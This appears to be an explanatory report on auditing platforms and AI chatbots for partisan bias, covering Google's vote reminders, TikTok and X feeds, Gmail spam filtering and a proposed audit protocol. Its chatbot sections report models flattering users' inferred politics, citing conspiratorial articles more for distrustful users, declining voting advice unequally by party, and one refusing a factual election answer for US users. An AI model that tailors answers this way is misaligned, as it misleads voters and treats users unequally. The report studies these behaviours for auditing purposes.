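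But a vote reminder contains no news about a candidate, and the experiments did not measure turnout, so they can't show how many votes a reminder adds, let alone whether Google sent one selectively. American voters in a presidential election also know far more about the candidates than the participants knew about the two Australian candidates.

### The estimates of millions of votes

Epstein has combined his laboratory results with data from the panels to estimate how many votes Google shifted. For 2016, he assumed that the pro-Clinton lean in search results moved undecided voters as much as biased rankings had in his experiments, which gave an estimate of at least 2.6 million votes. Michael McDonald, a political scientist at the University of Florida, told Business Insider he doubted that an experiment about an Australian election could support an estimate for an American one, where voters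 have party loyalties and many other sources of information. Rick Pildes of New York University accepted that technology companies could sway elections but called it "massively irresponsible" to claim to know so specifically what had moved millions of voters.

The Washington Examiner's *‘Strongly biased in favor of liberals’* gave a figure of at least 6 million votes for 2020. Epstein explained in the Gatestone talk that this figure extrapolates the bias in a few swing states to the whole country and assumes it lasted for months. He also said that conservatives saw slightly more liberal-leaning search results than liberals did. That is a different accusation from sending vote reminders only to liberals, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

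The reminder alone could not have moved millions of votes unless it was far more effective than the reminders researchers have tested. With an effect of 0.25 percentage points and a net loyalty of 0.9, shifting one million votes would require about 440 million recipients, but the country has only roughly 245 million eligible voters. Epstein pointed out in the senators' letter that Americans see Google's home page 500 million times a day, but one person may account for many of those views. By his own account, conservatives also received the reminder for the last five days, including election day, so the selective period could have changed the vote by no more than the effect of four extra days of reminders.

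Epstein has also said that a one-sided reminder on election day could easily give a candidate 450,000 extra votes. The 2023 paper describes this as a simple extrapolation from Facebook's 2010 experiment. The figure is larger than the experiment's published estimate of 340,000 extra votes for both sides combined.

His statements about what Google has done have varied. In 2019 he told Lucas that he had "never claimed that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election". In his 2023 testimony he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016 "using subliminal techniques". He told both committees that Google would be able to shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024, which is an estimate of its power and not a finding about its conduct.

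### The "where to vote" map in 2024

On election day, 5 November 2024, people noticed that Google showed a map for finding a polling place when they searched "where can I vote for Harris", but not when they searched "where can I vote for Trump". Elon Musk, who owns X and was supporting Trump, shared a post about it. *Google results for voting locations in U.S. elections* (Koronen, 2024) reports that the post had 52.3 million views within a day.

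Google replied on X less than an hour after Musk's post. It said the software had treated "Harris" as a place name because Harris is also a county in Texas. The company added that the same thing happened with "Vance", the name of a county in North Carolina and of Trump's running mate.

Comparing searches for "Harris" and "Trump" could not show whether Google was favouring Democrats or recognising place names, because Harris is both the Democrat's name and the name of a county. "Vance" is a better test because it is a Republican's name and also a place name. Searching with it produced the map, as expected if the software was responding to place names but not if Google was favouring Democrats. FactCheck.org, in *Google’s ‘Where to Vote’ Search Result Reflects Quirk of Candidate Surname* (2024), also quotes a readers' note on X that listed Walz, the name of Harris's running mate, among the words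 that did not produce the map.

| Name in the search | Party | County of that name | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Democratic | Yes | Yes |
| Vance | Republican | Yes | Yes |
| Trump | Republican | No | No |
| Walz | Democratic | No | No |

The map appeared when the name searched was also a place name, regardless of the candidate's party. FactCheck.org found the same pattern in its own searches. Jones, Davis and Franklin, which are also places, produced the map, while adding Harris's first name made it disappear.

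Harris County's name explains only why the map appeared. Once it did, people could enter any address. This is why the map also worked for addresses outside the county, which The Federalist's *Google Forced To Fix Search Engine After Getting Caught Interfering In Election* (2024) raised as an objection. Google fixed the fault within four hours, and Fortune (2024) reports that Musk thanked the company for the clarification.

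The fault was accidental, but it affected the two candidates' supporters differently, because people who searched for where to vote for Harris got more help than people who searched for where to vote for Trump. Google said very few people searched for polling places this way, so the effect on votes was probably tiny.

Outsiders could settle the matter in hours because the result depended on the words in the search, which anyone could type. The 2020 reminder supposedly depended on the user, and after 29 October there was no difference left to reproduce. Before then, a researcher could have opened the home page on one computer, signed in first to a liberal volunteer's account and then to a conservative's, and repeated this with several pairs, varying which account came first. If the reminder had appeared only for the liberal accounts, the browser, the location and the recording software could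 be ruled out as the cause. The researcher would then have had to match the accounts on age and other traits to find out whether Google was responding to politics or to something else about them.

Such comparisons are becoming relevant to AI products. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) announced that Google would include official voting information in AI Mode and AI Overviews, and soon in the Gemini app. In late October 2026, users found that AI Mode would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) describes how a journalist in Britain got the answer "Biden" until she switched her connection to an American address, after which AI Mode refused to answer. Because she changed only the country, the comparison showed that the American address triggered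 the refusal, but not why. Google called it a technical gap, and Molloy pointed out that nobody outside the company could check that explanation.

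## Test accounts on social feeds, search engines and e-mail

Test accounts avoid many of the ordinary differences that could explain the gap among Epstein's volunteers. Researchers have used them to compare what each party's supporters would see on TikTok and X, what search engines return in different places, and which campaign e-mails reach the inbox.

### How a test-account audit works

The auditor sets up similar accounts, then gives each one a political history, for example by having it watch only Democratic or only Republican videos. All the accounts then follow the same schedule while software records what the platform shows them. People or AI models label each item by party, and the auditor compares what each group was shown.

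An auditor who doesn't check whether a test account's training worked could mistake failed training for equal treatment. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations meaningfully political. The researchers added active searches to the training, then checked about 60 recommendations per account to see whether they reflected the intended leaning.

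When the training works, a personalised feed will show the two groups different content simply because their histories differ. Auditors can instead check whether Republican accounts see as much Republican content as Democratic accounts see Democratic content. A feed can fail that test even if nobody designed it to favour a party.

### TikTok before the 2024 US election

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new TikTok accounts every week from the end of April 2024 until the election. Each ran on its own phone, with a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia and a stated age of 22 to 24. Each week, nine accounts were Democratic, nine were Republican and three had no political history. The researchers reset every phone after a week so that nothing from one account could affect the next.

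Ibrahim and colleagues trained each partisan account by having it play up to 400 videos from its party's channels, for a minute each. To keep the training comparable, they paired Democratic and Republican channels that had similar numbers of followers and likes. After a one-day pause, the account spent six days on the "For You" page, where TikTok's algorithm chooses nearly everything, and played ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each.

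Of the 567 accounts, 323 ran long enough to be useful. Internet failures and TikTok's bot detection stopped some of the others, and the rest watched too few videos. The registered plan required at least 500 recommended videos per account, but the researchers lowered this to 150 because they had overestimated how many the accounts would watch. Three AI models then labelled, by majority vote, the videos that had English transcripts, about 23% of the total.

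Republican accounts saw about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content favouring the other party. The paper gives these differences as percentages, but they seem to be percentage points. In relative terms, Democratic accounts saw about twice as much cross-party content as Republican accounts (17% compared with 8%). Attacks account for most of this gap. Democratic accounts saw attacks on Democrats 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw attacks on Republicans 5.8% of the time.

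To test whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated 48 versions of an algorithm that chose videos in proportion to their likes, comments, followers or similar measures. None produced a skew as large as the real one. According to the paper's earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), choosing videos by most of these measures would have favoured Democrats.

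Another possibility is that Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans engage with Democratic ones, which would teach TikTok to show Republican videos to both sides. The comments did not show this pattern. On Republican videos, 8.5% of comments took the Democratic side, while on Democratic videos 12.9% took the Republican side, a difference that could be due to chance.

TikTok also has data outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch each video. Republican videos led on comments, likes, plays and shares. To explain the skew, their lead on a hidden measure would have to be 9.4 times their combined lead on those four. Hidden popularity is therefore a less likely explanation, but it is still possible because a small lead in likes could accompany a large lead in viewing time.

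The supply of videos is harder to assess. In the earlier version, Ibrahim and colleagues report that the 50 most-followed Democratic channels in their data had published about 84,000 videos, compared with 49,000 for the 50 most-followed Republican channels. This is evidence against a surplus of Republican videos. But the totals include videos on every subject and leave out thousands of smaller channels, which together might have published more Republican videos than Democratic ones.

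The training may have contributed to the skew. Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to office-holders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the kind of channel they watch, it may have steered the Republican accounts towards creators who post more partisan material. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this and say their data cannot show whether the skew came from the algorithm's rules, the supply of content or something else. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, mentions that their earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew, so their methods do not always find a skew towards the same party.

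The team also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were seeing more content that favoured their own party. This only weakly supports the audit's findings, because the questions covered the year from March 2024. Trump won the election and returned to office during that year, so pro-Trump videos would probably have become more common anyway.

Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 accounts during the same election. They varied the accounts' interest in news and politics to study how much news and political content TikTok recommended, not whether it favoured a party.

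### X in the United States and Germany

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) used 120 test accounts on X. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. The accounts did not like, click or reply to anything, so following was the only way they signalled a political preference. Over six weeks around the 2024 election, the researchers collected 9.8 million posts and analysed those from people the accounts did not follow.

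X mostly gave partisan accounts more of what they had chosen. It showed left-leaning accounts more of left-leaning commentators and less of right-leaning ones than it showed the balanced accounts, and it did the reverse for right-leaning accounts. The boost averaged 37% on the left and 30% on the right.

Accounts that followed nobody were shown more posts from the right than from the left. Among the 20 people X showed them most, right-leaning posters received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the shares were 31% and 21%. Balanced accounts received a roughly even mix, so following a few outlets and both candidates removed most of the lean. Few established users follow nobody, which limits how many people this default could have affected.

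Unlike the TikTok researchers, Ye and colleagues did not test whether engagement or the supply of posts could explain the lean. Right-leaning users may have posted more, attracted more replies or been more likely to pay for subscriptions, and X reportedly promotes subscribers' posts. Every new account also received the lean by default, so it is closer to a uniform slant than to differential nudging.

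Ye and colleagues kept their accounts passive so that they could separate X's choices from the users' own. Real users interact, which can change what they see. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes an older experiment on Twitter in which the accounts also posted, so their feeds reflected both the platform's choices and their own activity. Accounts that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre, while those that started with right-leaning sources stayed conservative.

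*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) used only two accounts, which followed the same 64 politicians from eight parties. Software saved the top 35 posts of each feed every half-hour for four weeks, or about 47,000 posts per account. The far-right AfD received more space than any other party, but this could happen without X favoring it if its politicians posted more often or drew more replies. Because both accounts had the same political history, the study also couldn't show whether X treated left- and right-leaning users differently.

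No test-account audit of a social feed during the 2026 midterms seems to have appeared yet.

### Search engines and two assistants

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran 25 bots in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The bots typed, scrolled and clicked like people as they searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo with neutral queries such as "European elections 2024". The researchers also asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot similar questions. They repeated the method for the US presidential election from 15 counties with different voting histories.

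In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all the others combined. Damião and colleagues found more mentions of the far right than polls, past elections or news coverage would predict. These counts don't show whether the mentions were favorable. The search results were headlines and web addresses, and a headline warning about a far-right party would count the same as one praising it.

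In the United States, the search engines named the two parties about equally often, with a small but consistent lean towards Republicans. The researchers also searched for the election's most important issues, and 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. That figure fell to 62% when the economy was excluded, an issue that is important to both parties' voters but somewhat more so to Republicans. The other three search engines were more balanced.

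The comparison between counties comes closest to a test for differential nudging. Damião and colleagues found no notable difference between Republican and Democratic areas in how often each party appeared. But a county is only a rough guide to a person's politics, and the bots had no political history. A search engine that treats the counties alike could still treat signed-in Republicans and Democrats differently.

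There is less evidence about assistants, with 128 answers in Europe and 77 in the United States. ChatGPT mentioned issues that mattered much more to Republicans almost twice as often as those that mattered much more to Democrats, while Copilot's answers resembled Bing's results. The bots asked neutral questions, so the tests could not show whether either assistant would change its answers for users who revealed their politics.

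### Campaign e-mails that go to spam

If an e-mail service sent more of one party's mail, including its reminders to vote, to the spam folder, the effect would be like that of a selective reminder to the other party's supporters. The effect on votes would probably be small, because many people overlook e-mailed reminders even when they reach the inbox.

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, published a test of Gmail in 2020. The test began after several advocacy groups, mostly on the left, noticed that fewer Gmail users were opening their messages. The groups supplied data on the drop, but the newsroom designed and ran the test itself. It opened one new Gmail account, signed up with 231 candidates and political groups, and left every message unopened for four months. Of the 5,134 e-mails that arrived, Gmail sent 11% to the main inbox, 50% to the promotions tab and 40% to spam.

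Treatment varied widely between candidates for president, even within a party:

| Candidate | Party | E-mails | Main inbox | Promotions | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Buttigieg | Democratic | 43 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Bernie Sanders | Democratic | 111 | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Joe Biden | Democratic | 91 | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| Beto O'Rourke | Democratic | 46 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Bill Weld | Republican | 103 | 3% | 29% | 68% |
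| Joe Walsh | Republican | 91 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

In the test, 80% of the e-mails from Republican presidential candidates went to spam, compared with 22% of those from Democrats. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the 194 Republican e-mails came from only two senders and are closer to two independent observations than to 194. Both senders were long-shot challengers to Trump, whose own campaign sent nothing to the account. E-mails from O'Rourke, a Democrat, went to spam as often as the two Republicans' e-mails.

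Researchers at North Carolina State University ran a much larger test during the 2020 general election, using more than a hundred accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The share of campaign messages that Gmail marked as spam was about 59 percentage points higher for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. On Outlook and Yahoo, the share was higher for left-wing candidates, by about 20 and 14 points respectively. The gap on Gmail shrank sharply when the researchers moved campaign messages from the spam folder to the inbox. Because the same campaigns had different results on the three services, the senders' behaviour can't fully explain the gaps. But the filters might have differed in how they scored the same behaviour, without using the senders' politics as a factor.

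The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail sent the committee's emails to spam at the end of each month, when donations usually peak. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in August 2023 and an amended version in July 2024. He ruled that the committee had not plausibly alleged bad faith, so a federal law that protects companies' filtering decisions covered Google. Both rulings came before the two sides had exchanged evidence, so they did not settle whether the filter treated the two political parties' emails differently, or why.

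Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* repeated the accusation in 2026, citing a test by Inbox.GOP, whose name indicates its Republican allegiance. Across more than 12,000 e-mails over 90 days, 64% of Democratic messages reached the inbox, compared with 46% of Republican ones. The gap widened to about 30 points in the last week. The article, published in a conservative outlet, omits who paid for the test, how many senders it covered and how Inbox.GOP chose them.

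Google rejected a similar complaint in 2025, saying that its filters apply equally to all senders and respond to signals such as whether users mark a message as spam. Townhall argues the new test seems to refute this, because Inbox.GOP's accounts opened and clicked on both parties' messages equally. This controls for how the test accounts behaved, but not for how millions of other recipients responded to the same senders.

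Campaigns affect those responses. A campaign that writes several times a day, or buys a list of people who never asked to hear from it, will probably attract more spam complaints. The Markup found an example of list-sharing when a congressional campaign wrote to an address that the newsroom had given only to a different campaign. If Republican campaigns wrote more often or used more shared or bought lists than Democratic campaigns in 2026, a filter that treated both parties alike could catch more Republican mail.

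An auditor could separate the filter's effect from that of the senders' behaviour by creating the senders as well. New addresses with the same technical set-up could send test accounts the same messages on the same schedule, with only the party's name and candidates varied at random. If one party's messages still went to spam more often, the campaigns' past behaviour could not explain it. This test would not cover filtering based on each real campaign's record of complaints, which is the explanation Google gives.

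### From test accounts to real users

Audits with test accounts measure what a platform shows, but not how people react to it. To measure the reaction, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). They were able to do this without X's cooperation because users could choose their feed in the settings.

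Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of people's opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Party identification did not change, and the researchers did not measure votes. The results come from about 1,200 people, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

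Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. An auditor who only compared the two feeds could therefore miss part of the algorithm's influence.

Some participants also let a browser extension record their feeds, which provides a check on the test accounts. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Among Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. The lean that Ye and colleagues found in the feeds of empty accounts in 2024 thus also appeared in real users' feeds a year earlier, though it was smaller.

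A difference between test accounts may not extend to most real users. Suppose an assistant reminded only liberal users to vote, and only if their accounts were new. An auditor testing with new accounts would see all of the liberal accounts get reminders and none of the conservative ones. But if new accounts made up 2% of the assistant's users, the 3,900 votes in the earlier reminder scenario would fall to about 80. The auditor could check for this by repeating the test with older accounts. Changing one trait at a time could also show what triggers the difference, but only evidence from inside the company could show whether anyone intended it.

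## Simulated voters who question chatbots

Auditors of a social feed can count the posts that each test account receives. An assistant mostly responds to what users ask, so its auditor must also decide what to ask and how to convey the user's politics. Most audits of assistants use simulated voters.

### Why assistants are harder to audit than feeds

Metaxa and Engler describe four difficulties for auditors. Answers vary at random, and they also change when a company updates the model or its hidden instructions. They usually leave no public record, so nobody can find out later what an assistant would have answered at an earlier date. The model is part of a larger product, whose filters and search tools also affect what the user sees. Finally, memory features make answers differ between users. In preliminary work, Metaxa and Engler found that auditors should repeat a prompt 15 to 25 times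 to get a reliable result.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, some of which began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. The project cost $33,482 plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, or about 0.3 cents per answer.

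The daily record showed several sudden changes, including on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October change matches a known update, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others were slight but persistent changes in wording. The 3 September change affected models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be a coincidence if both companies had updated their models that day. Cen and colleagues switched to a different version of Perplexity's model the same day, so they may also have changed something else in their own software. Auditors who monitor an assistant for months should therefore log every change they make to the audit.

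All the models changed their answers to some degree when the user mentioned a party or another personal detail. Among those compared, Gemini models changed their answers most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. Cen and colleagues measured this by converting each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then calculating the distance between the numbers for two answers. The distance shows how much the answers differ, but not whether the difference favours a party.

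They sent their questions through an API, which lets software query a model directly, rather than through apps such as ChatGPT. The apps limited the number of messages, and they would have needed new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from influencing the next day's answers. But an API can omit instructions and safeguards that a company adds to its app. *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, reports that when the group tested Gemini through the API in 2024, Google objected that the answers could not be reproduced in its app. Google said that its own tests showed Gemini blocking election questions as intended. Auditors can answer this objection only by testing the app as well.

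### How the presumed questioner affects the answer

Many audits give a chatbot a political quiz and place its answers on a scale from left to right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes such a test on seven chatbots. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that these tests partly measure how much a model agrees with the person who seems to be asking.

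The researchers collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to multiple-choice questions from two political quizzes and from Pew surveys. Pew had published how real Democrats and Republicans answered, so the researchers could calculate which party's supporters each answer resembled more. They then took the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most and added one sentence to each: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

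| Stated identity of the questioner | Share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The conservative identity changed the answers much more than the progressive one did. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far the answers moved and found a ratio of eight to one. Counting questions instead gives a smaller ratio, with a change of 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative identity and 10 to 17 points for the progressive one.

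They attribute this to the models treating questioners as left-leaning by default. When they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time when the user stated no identity and 87% of the time for the progressive. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic.

The models' assumption that an academic is asking probably explains only a small part of their left lean. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the user as an ordinary American moved the answers to the right by 0.035 units, while introducing the user as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If the assumption were the main cause, introducing an ordinary American should have moved the answers further.

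A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as one would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right. They take this as a sign that models adapt to the questioner. But the correlation (0.80) comes from only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. Under either explanation, an auditor should follow Törnberg and Schimmel's recommendation to test several identities and report the result for each.

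### Politics that users imply or an assistant remembers

Few people state their party before asking a chatbot a question. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI models played personas with different political views who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. The chatbots adapted early in the conversations, and most strongly to personas with extreme views. They sometimes went on to encourage real-world action in line with the persona's views, though not necessarily voting.

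An assistant that agrees with everyone frames its answers differently for each side, but this changes the margin only if it affects one side more than the other. Confirming what people already believe would switch few votes, although it might make supporters of both parties more eager to vote.

AI-driven personas make the conversation more realistic but give the auditor less control. A persona worried about border security will ask different follow-up questions from one worried about deportations, so the answers will differ partly because the questions did. To avoid this, the auditor can let the conversations differ at first and then have every persona ask exactly the same final question.

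Hagar controlled his test more tightly by changing only a one-line note about the user. His framework, TRACE, runs a model inside open-source software that records everything the model receives and does. Researchers can change the memory, the instructions or the search tool while keeping the rest fixed. In 3,000 trials with questions about the 2026 midterms, a note that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources.

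A note that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat shifted them less, to the left, and that shift could be due to chance. Törnberg and Schimmel found the same asymmetry in opinions. In both studies the answers already leaned left, so they had less room to move further in that direction.

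The most worrying result involved a note describing the user as distrusting mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the midterms. With this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, compared with 24% without it. OpenAI's three models never cited such an article. A citation is not necessarily an endorsement, but it can lead the user to the article. TRACE can't show whether the companies' own apps would behave the same way, because those apps use different instructions and memory systems.

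### Voting advice

In other audits, auditors ask chatbots directly which party a simulated voter should choose. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports the Dutch data protection authority's conclusions. The authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said chatbots "consistently fail" as a voting aid and may steer people towards parties that don't share their views.

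To judge a chatbot's voting advice, an auditor needs to know which party would suit the voter. Researchers in Denmark built each fictitious voter from a real candidate's answers to a news outlet's questionnaire, so they knew which party's candidate shared that voter's views. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, according to *Researchers*, a 2026 University of Copenhagen news release. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Candidates have more consistent views than most voters, so ordinary users might get even less reliable advice.

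This kind of slant can be unintentional. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all tended to recommend Japan's Communist Party to left-leaning voters over other left-leaning parties. They traced the pattern to the party's website, which AI systems could read, while major Japanese news outlets blocked those systems.

*Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (Zilinsky, 2026) tested 12 models with simulated US voters who described themselves in a sentence and asked whether to vote Democratic or Republican. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* gives fuller results for voters with a party leaning, and *Partisan Bias in Algorithmic Advice*, an April 2026 conference paper, seems to report the same audit. For voters with a leaning, the models had to answer "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you".

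| Simulated voter | Democrat | Republican | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal | 94.2% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Socially and economically conservative | 0% | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Typically agrees with Democrats | 43.8% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Typically agrees with Republicans | 0% | 36.2% | 63.7% |
| Agrees with each party on some issues | 42% | 34% | about 24% |
| Disillusioned with both parties | 27.9% | 15.1% | about 57% |

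The models never advised a voter who leaned towards one party to vote for the other. They advised voters without a clear leaning to vote Democratic more often than Republican, but the direction depended on the company. Among eight models with a significant lean in their advice to disillusioned voters, six favoured Democrats, while xAI's and DeepSeek's models tended to recommend Republicans. These voters are also the most likely to be swayed by a recommendation.

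The recommendations given to partisan voters were all correct, but some models gave them to one party's supporters more often than the other's. Each model received 60 prompts from voters leaning towards each party. Gemini 3 Flash made ten recommendations to Democratic-leaning voters and none to Republican-leaning voters. Llama 4 Scout made 33 and 19 respectively, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 40 and 50. The evidence for any one model is weak, because Zilinsky repeated each prompt ten times with randomness set to zero. Gemini 3 Flash's ten recommendations could all be the same answer to one prompt. Still, an auditor who checks only whether the advice is correct could miss an assistant that refuses one party's supporters more often than the other's.

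Refusing everyone would remove this difference, but it would also give up a possible benefit. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* argues that chatbots could make informed voting more accessible, because existing voting-advice websites mainly attract educated people who already follow politics.

### Unequal answers by language and state

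The quality of practical information about voting also varies between groups of users. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states, with each question asked in both English and Spanish. For ordinary questions about voting, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones, while 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

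All six models did worse in Spanish, but the gap ranged from 7 points for GPT-5.5 to more than 20 for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini. If Spanish-speaking users in a state leaned towards one party, that party's supporters would more often miss a deadline or arrive without the right documents.

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be random. They used the API for every model except Meta's. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely.

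States United found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google in early 2026, compared with error rates of 7% to 8% a few months earlier. This conflicts less with the institute's results than it seems to, because many of the answers the institute marked down were correct but incomplete. States United also found that every written answer it collected about candidates for governor of Arizona omitted someone, compared with 44% of those about Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still filing.

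### Whether anyone has measured selective reminders

No published audit seems to have tested whether an assistant gives one party's supporters more reminders to vote. States United came closest, because it counted how often each assistant referred users to their state's official election website and included a Google account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. But all 79 of that account's answers were collected after Google switched to lists of links in February, while many of the anonymous browser's answers came from before the switch, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the account's history from that of the new format.

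When both the sceptical account and the anonymous browser received only links, the account got an average of 1.9 links to state government sites per answer and the browser got 1.6. This gives no sign that Google withheld official links from the sceptic, but one account cannot represent a political group. States United recorded a referral rate of zero for these answers, despite their state links, because they contained no text recommending a state website. An auditor of reminders must therefore decide beforehand whether a bare link counts.

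The data that Cen and colleagues published could support a first test. They asked 16 questions about the election process almost every day, including versions in which the simulated user identified as a Democrat or a Republican. By election day, the 12 models had given about 20,000 answers for each party. A researcher could count how often each group received a deadline, a link or encouragement to vote. But the answers are poorly suited to this because Cen and colleagues asked for at most 100 words and cut off longer replies. This may have removed extra advice such as reminders to vote.

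Answers collected through an API also omit some of the most important messages. Claude's app shows people who ask about elections a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The banner is separate from the model's answer, so an auditor using the API would not see it. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, wrote that Google was also delivering its official voting information through interactive tools. An audit of reminders would need to record the whole screen, including any interactive tools.

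### A protocol for auditing reminders

An auditor could begin with 100 pairs of accounts in the assistant's own app, matched on state, stated age and type of device. During a few everyday conversations, one randomly chosen account in each pair would mention supporting the Democratic candidate for governor, and the other would mention supporting the Republican. Another 100 accounts would mention only a houseplant, like Hagar's placebo. The auditor would then check the memory settings to confirm that the app had stored the intended detail.

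Next, both accounts in a pair would open a new conversation and ask the same neutral question within the same hour. The question should leave room for a reminder without requiring one. In States United's data, ChatGPT mentioned an official state website in 88% of its answers about polling places but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. A question such as "Which offices are on the ballot this year?" therefore leaves more room for the two accounts' answers to differ than "Where do I vote?" Each pair would ask ten questions drawn at random from a list of 40, so that a few questions did not determine the result. The wording should resemble a real user's message, because survey-style questions can suggest that a researcher is asking.

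For each answer, the auditor would record whether the assistant volunteered a date or deadline, an official link, or encouragement to vote. Banners and phone notifications would count too. The main measure would be the share of answers with at least one of these. Scorers, who again should not know which account received each answer, would separately note anything that might discourage voting.

If the assistant includes a reminder in 39% of answers to one party's supporters and 29% of answers to the other's, detecting the gap takes about 350 independent answers per party. If answers to the same account have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them provide about as much information as 3.6 independent answers, so 100 accounts per party with ten answers each are just enough. Adding accounts would again help more than asking each question 15 to 25 times.

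Even if the audit found exactly equal rates, the true gap could be as large as about 7 points. In the imaginary state with 3.5 million users, a 7-point gap in reminders shown to every user would move the margin by about 280 votes, and a gap limited to the 3% of adults who ask how to vote would move it by fewer than 20. An audit of this size could therefore miss a bias, but a bias that small would probably decide only an extremely close contest.

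A reminder shown to every user matters far more than one given on request, so the auditor should also use each account to ask about something unrelated to politics, such as a recipe, and leave notifications on. The auditor would repeat these steps before the registration deadline, at the start of early voting and in the last week before the election, and would name one of these rounds in advance as the main test.

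If a gap appeared, further tests could narrow down the cause.

| Follow-up test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the accounts' memory | The gap disappears | The assistant was using stored details about the user |
| Send the same question and note through the API | The gap disappears | Something in the app causes it, such as a banner or hidden instructions |
| Ask about a non-political task, such as filing taxes | A similar gap appears | The assistant gives one group more practical advice of every kind |
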